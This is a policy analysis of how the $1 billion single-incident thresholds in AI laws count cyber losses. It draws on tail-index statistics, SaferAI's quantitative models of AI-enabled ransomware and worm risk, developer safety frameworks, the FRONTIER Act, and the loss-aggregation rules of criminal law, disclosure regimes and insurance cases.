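Here *m* is the smallest loss that the distribution covers, and *a* is the tail index. A lower index means that large losses are more common. Losses above $200 million are half as common as losses above $100 million when *a* is 1, and a quarter as common when *a* is 2.

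If *a* is above 1, the average loss is *m* × *a*/(*a* − 1). The incidents above a threshold *t* follow the same law with *t* as their minimum, so their average is *t* × *a*/(*a* − 1). They make up a fraction (*m*/*t*)^*a* of all incidents. Multiplying that fraction by their average, and dividing by the average of all incidents, gives their share of the total loss:

(*m*/*t*)^(*a* − 1)

Suppose that *m* is $1 million and *t* is $1 billion, so *m*/*t* is one thousandth.

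| Tail index *a* | Average loss | Incidents above $1 billion | Share of all loss from them | Share from smaller incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $11 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | $6 million | 1 in 4,000 | 25% | 75% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 1 in 32,000 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | $2 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |

A test that counts only billion-dollar incidents includes half of the dollar losses when *a* is 1.1 but almost none when *a* is 1.5.

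The choice of threshold matters much less. If incidents count separately, halving *t* to the $500 million in SB 1047 raises the captured share of losses only from 50% to 54% when *a* is 1.1, and from 3% to about 4.5% when *a* is 1.5.

### What is known about the tail index

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, citing Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cites the same two works for the same range, so it adds no independent support. Some papers use the reciprocal of this index, so a larger value means a heavier tail. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), for example, 0.65 would appear as about 1.5.

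The formula for the share doesn't work for an index of 0.6 to 0.7, because the average of a Pareto distribution is infinite when the index is below 1. In practice, the average of the recorded losses never settles, because sooner or later a loss is large enough to push it up again. Actual losses can't be infinite, since firms and economies have only so much to lose. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* mentions one remedy, which is to cut the distribution off at some maximum.

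The result then depends on the maximum loss per incident. With *a* at 0.65 and *m* still at $1 million, incidents above $1 billion account for 58% of all loss if the maximum is $10 billion, 81% if it is $100 billion, and 92% if it is $1 trillion. Nobody has observed a cyber loss near the two higher limits, so choosing between them requires a judgment about what could happen.

In Verizon's claims, the top 10% of losses start at $920,000 and the top 2.5% at $5 million, so raising the cutoff by a factor of 5.4 leaves a quarter as many losses above it. A Pareto law through those two points has an index of about 0.8, which is below 1, like the published range. This is only a rough check, and applying it to losses of $1 billion, 200 times the larger figure, assumes that the same pattern continues that far.

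The Pareto law may not hold for the largest losses. Losses are also often described by a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms follow a bell curve. It resembles a Pareto law over the middle range but falls off faster at the top, and its mean is always finite. A log-normal curve that matches Cyentia's median and its 95th-percentile loss of $32 million has a mean of $11 million, close to the $14 million mean in the data. On that curve, incidents above $1 billion account for about 26% of total losses. Both curves fit ordinary incidents tolerably well, and the data contain too few extremely large ones to show which curve is better.

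The tail also changes over time. Cyentia found that between 2008 and 2024, the 90th-percentile loss rose from $5 million to $27.6 million for ransomware but fell from $221 million to $7.4 million for other intrusions. A tail index estimated from the past decade therefore combines crimes whose largest losses were moving in opposite directions, and it may be a poor guide to the next decade.

Most of this evidence records each firm's loss separately, but a cascading loss may be one incident in law. Grouping records can combine much smaller losses into a billion-dollar event. In the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which examined 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, NotPetya accounted for $3.5 billion, nearly a fifth of all the losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) concentrates on events with several victims and argues that small and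 large ones plausibly follow a single power law, the family that includes the Pareto law. A proper test would need many more samples than the literature contains, according to the paper, so there is least data for the power-law index of multi-victim events, which would matter most for the single-incident test.

### How much the single-incident test leaves out

For attacks on companies, the evidence is consistent with almost any share of the loss falling below the threshold. If the tail index is as low as the published estimates, a few huge events account for most of the loss, and a test that counts each incident separately leaves out less than half of it. If the index is 1.5, the test leaves out 97%. The low estimates have more direct support, but they come from firm-level records with much missing data. A log-normal curve fitted to similar records puts about three-quarters of the loss below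 the threshold.

Fraud against individuals is a much clearer case because it doesn't require estimating a tail index. Victims can't lose more than they own or can borrow, which for any ordinary household is far less than $1 billion. If each victim is a separate incident, the test leaves out essentially all of the $17.7 billion of online fraud that Americans reported to IC3 in 2025. If a whole scheme counts as one incident, the largest schemes might pass the threshold, depending on how many victims the same criminals defrauded.

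These shares are upper limits on how much more loss a broader aggregation rule could count. Many small incidents are unrelated, so adding up losses by scheme or by attacker would still leave them out. The shares also include every kind of economic loss, such as lost income, which may not be damage to property under the AI laws. A better estimate would require records that group losses by attacker and by method, and that separate stolen or damaged property from other costs.

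## How a developer could forecast a billion-dollar loss

A developer assessing a new model has to estimate losses from attacks that nobody has yet tried with it, but loss statistics describe only past attacks. SB 53 covers only roughly five to eight large developers, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law requires them to consider "foreseeable and material" risks but doesn't include a method for estimating one.

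Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long estimated risk by describing a sequence of events that ends in harm, then estimating how likely each step is and how bad the result would be. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation SaferAI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues adapt this approach to AI.

### A scenario and four numbers

The method starts with a scenario that specifies an attacker, a type of victim and a way of attacking. Four numbers then give the expected loss per year:

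attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

The developer works this out once for a world without useful AI and once for a world where the attackers have the model. The increase from the first result to the second is called the "uplift". A model can change any of the four numbers. If it replaces a skilled programmer, more people can attack. If it automates the slow parts of an intrusion, each attacker can make more attempts. If it finds software flaws, each attempt is more likely to succeed, and if it chooses richer victims, each successful attack causes a larger loss.

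A forecast can estimate the expected loss, which is an average over everything that might happen in a year, or the probability that losses exceed a given sum. Murray and colleagues give examples of both, a claim that expected annual cyber damage exceeds $1 billion and a probability that annual damage exceeds some amount. Both examples cover a whole year's damage, whereas the thresholds in the AI laws apply to a single incident. A developer could use the same method for the laws, but would also have to forecast the size of individual incidents.

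### Ransomware against small firms

SaferAI published its cyber estimates separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, including phishing, data theft, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage. In the scenario it explains most fully, gangs of about ten people break into firms with $10 million to $50 million of revenue, copy their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The estimates below assume the gangs get no useful help from AI. The low and high values are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

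| Input | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs attacking in this way | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The average ransom is low because only 30% of victims are assumed to pay. The 6.4% chance of success is the product of the chances of nine steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. Each step has a 50% to 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, but the attack fails if any step fails.

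Ten gangs making 200 attempts each would succeed 128 times a year. At $815,000 per success, the expected loss is about $104 million. This shortcut multiplies best guesses and ignores the lopsided ranges around them. The best guess is ten gangs, but the number could plausibly be anywhere from one to 40, so the true average loss is probably above $104 million. SaferAI accounts for this with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from each range many times to produce a spread of results.

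Now suppose, using invented figures, that a new model doubles the number of gangs to 20, raises each gang's attempts to 300 a year and makes each of the nine steps a tenth more likely to work. The improvements multiply across the steps, so an attempt's chance of success rises from 6.4% to about 15%. The gangs would then succeed about 900 times a year, and the expected loss would be about $734 million, seven times as much as before.

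Yet the chance that any one of these attacks costs $1 billion is practically zero, because no victim has more than $50 million of revenue. The chance is also practically zero for one gang's attacks added together, since an average gang causes about $37 million of damage a year. But the yearly total for all 20 gangs could easily pass $1 billion. That would take about 1,230 successful attacks, 36% more than the best guess, and the estimate of the number of gangs alone could be wrong by much more than 36%.

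### A rare worm

A worm has the opposite pattern. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five groups each try once a year to spread a destructive worm through a widely used program, and that a successful worm costs $5 billion, half the usual figure for NotPetya. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.3% chance with it.

| | Ransomware against small firms | Worm |
|---|---|---|
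| Expected yearly loss without the model | $104 million | $25 million |
| Expected yearly loss with the model | $734 million | $75 million |
| Yearly chance of a single incident above $1 billion, with the model | Practically zero | 1.5% |

The ransomware's expected loss is almost ten times the worm's, but only the worm counts under the dollar threshold. A developer that followed the statutory definition closely could therefore report the worm and leave out the ransomware, even though the model adds about $630 million a year to ransomware losses and only $50 million to worm losses.

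Expected loss is also a poor measure of how likely the worm is to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose the $5 billion is only an average, and nine out of ten successful worms cost $500 million while the tenth costs $45.5 billion. The expected loss is still $75 million a year, but the chance of passing $1 billion falls from 1.5% to 0.15%. To estimate that chance, a developer needs to know how likely different losses are, including the rare extremes that are hardest to estimate.

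Whether 1.5% is a "material" risk depends partly on the period, which the laws don't specify. A 1.5% yearly chance becomes about 7% over five years. Aviation rules are far more precise. Murray and colleagues note in the methodology paper that American regulators limit failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours.

To apply the state laws, a developer also needs to estimate the share of attacks in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which SaferAI's formula leaves out. If people steered two-thirds of the worm attempts, the relevant chance would fall to 0.5%. The ransomware gangs in SaferAI's scenario have people working on attacks every day, so most of their damage might not count even if one attack were large enough.

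### How experts supplied the numbers

The hardest step is estimating the four numbers from a test result. SaferAI used two public tests of hacking ability. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws for a model to find, exploit or repair. The researchers connected test scores to sums of money by ranking the tasks by difficulty and asking experts what would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve every task up to a given level.

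SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records, and gave a second set of estimates. This is a version of the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from each other's arguments without forcing them to agree.

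The nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small firms, because that scenario alone could require 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different kinds of specialist. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attacks has no such limit. They disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and at higher capability levels a few very large estimates strongly influenced the average.

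Some answers suggest the task was confusing. One expert's estimate for criminals with AI was a third of their estimate for criminals without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less confident, but some were not.

The language model's probabilities differed from the human experts' by 6% on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these numbers together, which widened the gaps. In the scenario that both groups estimated, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss was in places more than ten times the language model's. A developer could therefore change its forecast by a factor of ten by choosing different estimators. Nobody has measured the true figure, so this comparison can't establish which group was right.

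It also weakens the results for the other eight scenarios. The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to the language model, which gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so cut off some of the highest losses. They advise against using any of their exact numbers for decisions.

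The estimates for 2025 systems are also out of date. Systems then solved at most 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The estimates for more capable systems are more relevant to a model released now, but the human experts disagreed most about them.

### What these models leave out

SaferAI's cyber models estimate average yearly damage, so they don't directly give the chance of one enormous loss, which is what matters under the AI laws. The experts gave ranges for the average, and people find it hard to judge extreme events by intuition. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling the extremes separately, and recognise that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given sum.

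To forecast a billion-dollar loss, a developer could use catastrophe scenarios, which insurers rely on to plan for extreme losses. An analyst imagines one very large attack, such as one that disables a payment network, and adds up the losses across the economy. This helps estimate the size of the loss, but the developer still has to estimate how likely the attack is and how much its model changes that likelihood.

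The models also assume that criminals can use all of an AI system's capabilities. A developer's safeguards might stop some of them, and SaferAI suggests adding the probability of getting past the safeguards to the models. If safeguards stopped nine out of ten groups in the worm example, the AI system's contribution to the risk would fall by about nine-tenths. The models don't account for improvements in victims' defences either, so they may overstate the loss for both reasons. But they also can't include kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which would lead them to understate it.

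An analyst also has to decide what counts as one attack. SaferAI distinguishes an attack on one target from a campaign, in which a criminal may approach thousands of targets. In its model of criminals who steal and sell passwords, SaferAI counts attacks. A developer that forecasts losses attack by attack is in effect treating each attack as a separate "incident", a term the laws don't define, and may not realize it has made that choice.

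Other methods need less precise numbers. Murray and colleagues describe one that sorts harms and probabilities into broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. That could be enough for the dollar threshold, because a developer only needs to know which side of $1 billion a loss would fall on. Another method measures how much AI lowers an attacker's costs at the most expensive steps of an attack. It is easier to test than a forecast of total damage, but it doesn't estimate the victims' losses.

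### What developers measure instead

According to Murray and colleagues, the safety frameworks of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly set thresholds for what a model can do and attach safeguards to each one. If a model passes a test of hacking ability, for example, the company adds protections before release. The frameworks the researchers examined in 2025 had no thresholds for the risk itself.

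OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". Even $200 billion is 200 times the threshold in the state laws and 20 times the usual figure for the damage from NotPetya. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the worst risks would get the most attention, and says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

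OpenAI's definition is broader than those in the state laws because it covers any kind of economic damage, so lost income would count, and has no single-incident test, so in principle a vast number of small frauds could be added together. But its threshold is so high that neither difference is likely to matter for any cyber loss seen so far.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which draws on the frontier AI laws, covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" from developing, storing, using or deploying its most advanced models. That wording is close to SB 53's. For the framework to satisfy the state laws, "severe harm" would have to mean something much smaller than it does in the *Preparedness Framework*, because a risk assessment limited to losses of hundreds of billions of dollars would miss a worm that caused $5 billion in damage.

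When OpenAI assesses a particular model, the capability level has the more direct effect. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments.

A capability level is easier to check than a dollar forecast because other people can repeat the test. But it mainly provides evidence about one of the four numbers, the chance of success. A developer could reasonably treat a "critical" result as a sign that a billion-dollar loss is foreseeable. To decide whether the risk is also material, the developer would still need at least a rough estimate of how many criminals will get access to the model, how often they will try and what their victims will lose.

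### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act would make such estimates more important. The bill's July 2026 U.S. House text would require a developer with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed assessor. The assessor would check whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

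The assessor would report at least every six months, using tests and methods approved by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out not to meet the standard. That risk would give it a reason to be cautious, although the bill would also protect it from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic losses.

The bill doesn't define "anticipated benefits" or give a unit for comparing them with risks. If an assessor measures both in money and expects the model to produce $2 billion of benefits a year, those benefits far exceed the worm's expected yearly loss of $75 million. The yearly chance of the worm would have to rise from 1.5% to 40% for the two to be equal, so the benefits would still be larger if the forecast were too low by a factor of ten.

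Under this approach, a commercially successful model would almost always pass if its only danger were financial. An assessor could reach a stricter result by giving a disaster more weight than its expected cost, as people do when they buy insurance. The bill's wording allows this but doesn't require it.

The comparison also counts small, scattered benefits but not small, scattered losses. Ten million people who each save $200 would account for the whole $2 billion in benefits. But the $630 million a year in additional ransomware losses would be left out, because no single incident could exceed $1 billion. The bill doesn't specify whether benefits are net of smaller harms, so an assessor might subtract these losses from the benefits, but a developer could object that this counts losses that the definition excludes.

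The standard could also let a developer skip an inexpensive safeguard, even one that would halve the risk, because the developer meets the definition if a model's benefits already outweigh its risk. The greater the benefits, the less mitigation the model needs. Requiring every safeguard worth its cost would avoid both problems, but would take even more detailed estimates.

The forecast could have a more immediate effect in an emergency. If an assessor found that a model fell short of the standard in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the assessor would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model after making a written finding with a factual basis. The bill defines this risk only as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk and sets no minimum probability.

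### Whether uncertain forecasts can bind anyone

One objection is that nobody should face legal duties based on estimates that can differ by a factor of ten. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a version of this objection when analysing OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. She finds that even cyber capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation, and that the proposal would leave a government centre to develop them together with the companies it evaluates. She also notes that four years after Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the government had still not settled which incidents they must report.

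SB 53, however, mainly requires developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it a "very light-touch approach". A developer that makes a reasonable forecast in good faith doesn't break the law just because the forecast proves wrong. Khan herself considers transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's proposal for Congress to set up, because companies already publish frameworks and reports that could serve as templates.

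Disclosure can also improve poor forecasts. If a developer publishes its assumptions, critics can argue that it assumes too few attackers or too small a loss per attack. They can't do that with a phrase like "low risk". Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses barely change, the modelers have to explain why.

This reply depends on developers disclosing enough to check, and SB 53 doesn't require them to publish any of the four numbers. The summaries it requires could be a few paragraphs about test results. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

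An outside audit would help only partly. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal the developer would write the framework and the report and choose what to redact, while the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. She recommends a fixed list of contents and a confidential, unredacted copy for a regulator. For cyber losses, that list could include the scenarios considered, the range for each of the four numbers, the kinds of loss counted and the developer's definition of "single incident".

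The objection is therefore weak against a duty to disclose, since a forecast with a wide range is still informative if the developer publishes the range too. It is stronger against the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, where an estimate could determine whether a company may keep a model in use. When estimates differ as much as SaferAI's, the Secretary would need both a forecast and direct evidence of an attack or of a model's ability to carry one out.

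## How other laws and insurance contracts add up related losses

A shop assistant who takes $20 from the till every day for a year has committed either 365 petty thefts or one theft of $7,300, and the sentence may depend on how the thefts are counted. Thresholds in criminal law, disclosure rules and insurance contracts all raise this problem. Legislators, regulators and judges have dealt with it by grouping losses that share a victim, a period, an offender or a cause.

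The rules in other laws and insurance contracts do not bind a court interpreting an AI law, but lawyers on both sides would probably cite them. They also show the wording drafters use when they intend separate losses to count together.

### Thresholds in criminal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, sets a prison term of up to five years for recklessly damaging a computer if the loss reaches $5,000. Under the Act, the total includes losses to "1 or more persons during any 1-year period". Federal prosecutors, but not companies that sue the hacker, can also add losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting other computers. If someone does $100 of damage to each of 50 computers in a year, prosecutors can add up the losses to reach $5,000.

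In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a federal appeals court considered whether one intrusion must cause the whole $5,000 in damage. A company that ran a website matching truckers with freight had repeatedly broken into a competitor's site. The court held that the law has no single-act requirement, so the victim could add up the damage from several intrusions. The AI laws do contain the kind of single-incident test that the defendant in effect asked for.

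In California, stealing more than $950 is usually grand theft, which can be a felony. In *People v. Bailey* (1961), the state's supreme court allowed prosecutors to add up welfare payments that a woman had obtained by fraud. Each was below the threshold at the time, but she had taken them all under one intention, one general impulse and one plan. Legislators wrote this test into the Penal Code in 2022, and in 2024 voters made it easier to add thefts together.

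In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), the manager of a motorcycle dealership had arranged a string of fraudulent sales. The same court held that separate thefts can be separate crimes even if they belong to one scheme. A scheme can therefore justify adding up the value of many thefts without making them a single act.

### Rules for reporting incidents

American public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, included "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" in its definition of an incident. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it gave two examples of such a series: many small attacks on a company by the same attacker, and attacks by several attackers who exploit the same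 flaw in a company's systems.

The series never extends beyond one company, though. In 2024, the SEC likewise dealt with each company's disclosures separately when it penalised several companies for misleading investors about the hack of SolarWinds, a supplier of network software. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that the attacker had also reached the cloud platforms of five customers of one of these companies, Mimecast. These cases didn't apply the "series" wording, but they reflect the same concern with what each company's own investors need to know.

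The European Union has a more exact rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms under its digital resilience law, DORA. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. The firm then reports them in aggregated form, according to the European Union's *Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025).

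The European Union's *Recurring incidents* (2024) applies almost the same test to cloud providers and some other digital businesses. Its financial threshold is €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower. Suppose a cloud provider with €50 million of turnover suffers three failures in five months, all caused by the same software flaw and costing €200,000 each. None is reportable on financial grounds by itself, but together they are, because the losses total €600,000. If three different providers had one such failure each, none would have to report on that ground, because each firm counts only its own losses.

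### When repeated thefts are one occurrence

Many insurance policies set a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears, for each "occurrence", and often a maximum payment as well. Policies don't always define the word "occurrence", so courts have had to interpret it, much as they might have to interpret "incident".

The closest California case is *Eott Energy Corp. v. Storebrand International Insurance* (Croskey, 1996). Over 11 months, tanker drivers disconnected the meters at a fuel depot 653 times and stole $1.5 million of diesel, an average of about $2,300 each time. The owner's policy had a $100,000 deductible for each occurrence, so the insurer owed nothing if each theft was a separate occurrence, but up to $1.4 million if all 653 counted as one.

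The insurer quoted dictionaries that define an occurrence as an "incident" or "event", and argued that nobody would call 653 thefts one incident. The trial court agreed. On appeal, Croskey found the word ambiguous because the policy referred to "all claims" arising from "any one occurrence", which implied that one occurrence could produce several claims. A customer could reasonably expect claims with the same or a related cause to count as one loss. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether the drivers had conspired.

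The same rule can hurt a policyholder whose loss exceeds the policy's limit. When one person stole from a couple's storage unit over several days, the Ninth Circuit (2018) applied the California rule and held that the thefts were one occurrence, so the couple received the $103,000 limit only once.

In a more recent case, burglars emptied two vaults at a cannabis business. Justia's *Apex Solutions v. Falls Lake Insurance Management Co., Inc* reports that the appeals court found one occurrence, so a single $600,000 limit applied. According to Rough Notes' *Insurance-Related Court Cases*, the test was whether the burglars were working together, even if different people had opened each vault. By that standard, a criminal group could change its members during a campaign and the campaign would still count as one occurrence.

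Other states count losses differently. Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Finds Fuel Thefts Separated by Time and Space* describes a case under Florida law in which thieves took fuel from different pumps on different days over a year. The court treated each theft as a separate occurrence, so no single loss exceeded the deductible. Another part of the policy defined an occurrence to include a "series" of acts, but the court refused to apply that definition to the thefts.

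### What makes several losses one event

London's insurance market has developed a more general test through disputes over reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy for themselves. Reinsurance contracts often add up losses "arising out of one event".

The test comes from *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances*, an arbitration decided by Kerr (1972). In September 1970, Palestinian militants hijacked four airliners. They blew up one in Cairo soon after it landed, and held the other three at Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, before destroying them together several days later. Kerr had to decide which of the losses arose from one event.

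Kerr looked at how far the losses shared a cause, a place, a time and, where people had caused them, a purpose. Lawyers now call these the "unities". The three explosions at Dawson's Field were one event because they followed a single decision, the aircraft were parked close together, and all were destroyed within about ten minutes. The hijackings were not one event, because different people had carried them out in widely separated places. The militants had planned the hijackings together, but Kerr held that a plan can't be an event by itself.

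Kerr accepted that whether losses count as one occurrence depends partly on "the position and viewpoint of the observer". If a submarine attacks a convoy, the crews may see each sinking as a separate occurrence, while an admiral at headquarters may see one attack. In a later case over aircraft that Iraq seized at Kuwait's airport in 1990, the judge limited the choice of viewpoint to that of an informed observer in the position of the insured. He found that the capture of 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft was one occurrence, even though the last of them didn't leave until later.

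A British Airways aircraft at the same airport was a separate loss. Mondaq's *Murray Arnold Campbell Scott v The Copenhagen Reinsurance Company (UK) Limited* explains that the invasion trapped the aircraft, but it survived until the fighting about five months later. Its loss therefore differed from the others in both time and cause.

Losses from actions with a common cause and purpose may still not count as one event. After the fatal Hatfield rail crash of 2000, Britain's railway operator imposed speed restrictions across the network. CMS's *Clarification of 'event/occurrence' for aggregation of claims* reports that the judge found unity of cause and intent in the instructions behind the restrictions. But the response was gradual and varied from place to place, so it lacked unity of time and location.

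### Events and originating causes

Some contracts instead add up losses from one "originating cause". In *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field* (1996), Lord Mustill gave the main opinion, and Mackay, Goff and colleagues agreed with him that this phrase covers more than "one event". He described an event as something that happens "at a particular time, at a particular place, in a particular way", whereas a cause can be a continuing state of affairs or even the absence of something happening.

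The difference mattered in *Municipal Mutual Insurance Ltd v Sea Insurance Company Ltd & Ors* (Hobhouse, 1998). Thieves and vandals, probably acting independently, stripped parts from two mining machines at the Port of Sunderland over about 18 months. Some of the port insurer's reinsurance contracts applied only to losses above £500,000, and nobody could show that any one raid had caused that much damage. The contracts covered a series of occurrences attributable to "one source or original cause".

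Hobhouse held that the insurer could add up the losses within each year of cover because they had a common cause, the port's failure to guard the machines. He observed that the reinsurers would have had a powerful argument that each theft was separate under a simple "one event" clause.

Losses that seem to share a cause may still be counted separately if different people caused them. Mackay and colleagues describe an earlier judgment about three insurance underwriters who had all misjudged the same kind of risk. The judge found three originating causes because each underwriter had made the mistake separately. Two criminals who independently misuse the same AI model resemble these underwriters if the court looks at the criminals' decisions, but they resemble the thieves at the port if it looks at the developer's weak safeguards.

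### The World Trade Center

The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a much larger dispute. Silverstein Properties, which had recently leased the World Trade Center, had about $3.5 billion of insurance for each occurrence. Hijacked aircraft hit the two towers 17 minutes apart. The company and other owners could collect up to $3.5 billion if the attacks counted as one occurrence, and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

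Nearly all the World Trade Center's insurers had issued only temporary contracts, so courts had to establish which draft wording each had accepted. The broker's draft treated losses as one occurrence if they came from "one cause or … one series of similar causes", regardless of the period or area over which they occurred. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, Walker (2003) held that the September 11 attacks were a single occurrence under this definition. Where a contract left "occurrence" undefined, the word was ambiguous enough under New York law for a jury to decide what the parties had meant.

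The jury found that nine insurers had agreed to terms under which there were two occurrences. Walker (2006) upheld that verdict in *SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*, along with another jury's verdict that most of the remaining insurers had accepted the broker's definition. Claims Journal (2006) put the total payable at about $4.6 billion. The broker had written a broad definition to spare its client from paying several deductibles, but the loss was so large that the definition helped the insurers instead. In an AI law, by contrast, a broad definition of "incident" can only make the threshold easier to reach.

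Arbitrators in London applied the unities and concluded that there were two events. Field (2013) upheld their decision in *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors*. Although there was one plot, the arbitrators relied on the two separate hijackings and on the fact that what happened to one tower did not depend on what happened to the other. They wrote that an observer at the scene "would clearly have in his mind two incidents".

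The reinsurer argued that "event" should have a broad meaning because the contracts covered catastrophes. The contracts paid only if the aviation market as a whole lost at least a set amount, which ranged from $200 million to $500 million. A state could make a similar argument about the $1 billion threshold. Field wasn't persuaded that the arbitrators had read the clause too narrowly, but he decided only that they could reasonably reach their answer, not that it was the only reasonable one.

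Another set of arbitrators found that claims by people who had worked on the clean-up at the site arose from one event, and the court left that decision in place too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016) explains that the unities are an aid to judgment and that arbitrators needn't address each one. The harm to the workers came later and affected many people, but one event can cause losses over a long time. A long series of separate attacks is harder to treat as one event.

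### Rules that settle the count in advance

Reinsurers of natural disaster losses often avoid part of this argument with an hours clause, which limits one event to losses within a set period, commonly 72 or 168 hours. In *UnipolSai v Covéa* (2024), the English Court of Appeal applied a 168-hour clause to nurseries closed during the Covid-19 pandemic. If a nursery closed within the period, its insurer could also count the income lost after the period ended. By analogy, losses from a factory's five-week shutdown would count in full if the attack that caused it fell within the period, but losses from an attack on another factory a month later would not count.

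Catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer if a specified disaster happens, need equally clear terms. The insurer Beazley's first cyber bond, issued in January 2023, would pay if claims from one cyber catastrophe exceeded $300 million. Someone still has to decide which claims belong to that catastrophe. Later that year, the reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored a bond whose payout depended on how long a cloud service was down. Measuring an outage is much easier than adding up thousands of losses, but a bond like this covers only disasters that stop a service.

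The American terrorism insurance programme sets one loss threshold for each act and another for each calendar year. Under the 2019 renewal, the Treasury Secretary can't certify an act of terrorism unless it causes more than $5 million of insured losses. The government then shares insurers' losses only if all the certified acts in a calendar year together exceed $200 million. Five certified attacks causing $50 million of insured losses each would therefore pass the annual threshold. The Secretary's decision on certification is final, so nobody can ask a court to count the acts differently. Treasury certified nothing after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, so the programme offers little guidance on how an official would separate one act from another.

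### A campaign of 20,000 intrusions

Suppose two unconnected criminal groups use the same frontier model to break into 20,000 companies over 240 days. The companies lose an average of $60,000 each, or $1.2 billion in total. The model works without human oversight and gets in through three software flaws. All the losses are stolen money or the cost of restoring damaged data, so nobody disputes that they are property damage.

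| Losses added up by | Totals | Any above $500 million? | Any above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | $60,000 on average | No | No |
| Software flaw | $700 million, $300 million and $200 million | Yes, one | No |
| Criminal group | $1.1 billion and $100 million | Yes, one | Yes, one |
| AI model | $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes |

A court could also count together only losses caused by the same group using the same flaw. The larger group's largest total would then be between $600 million and $700 million, depending on how many of the smaller group's intrusions used that flaw. That would meet SB 1047's $500 million threshold but not a $1 billion threshold.

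Counting by group relies heavily on investigators attributing intrusions correctly. The larger group is responsible for about 18,300 intrusions and passes the $1 billion threshold by $100 million. If investigators wrongly attributed just over 9% of those intrusions to somebody else, the group's total would fall below the threshold. Such mistakes would be easy to make if criminals shared tools or sold each other stolen passwords.

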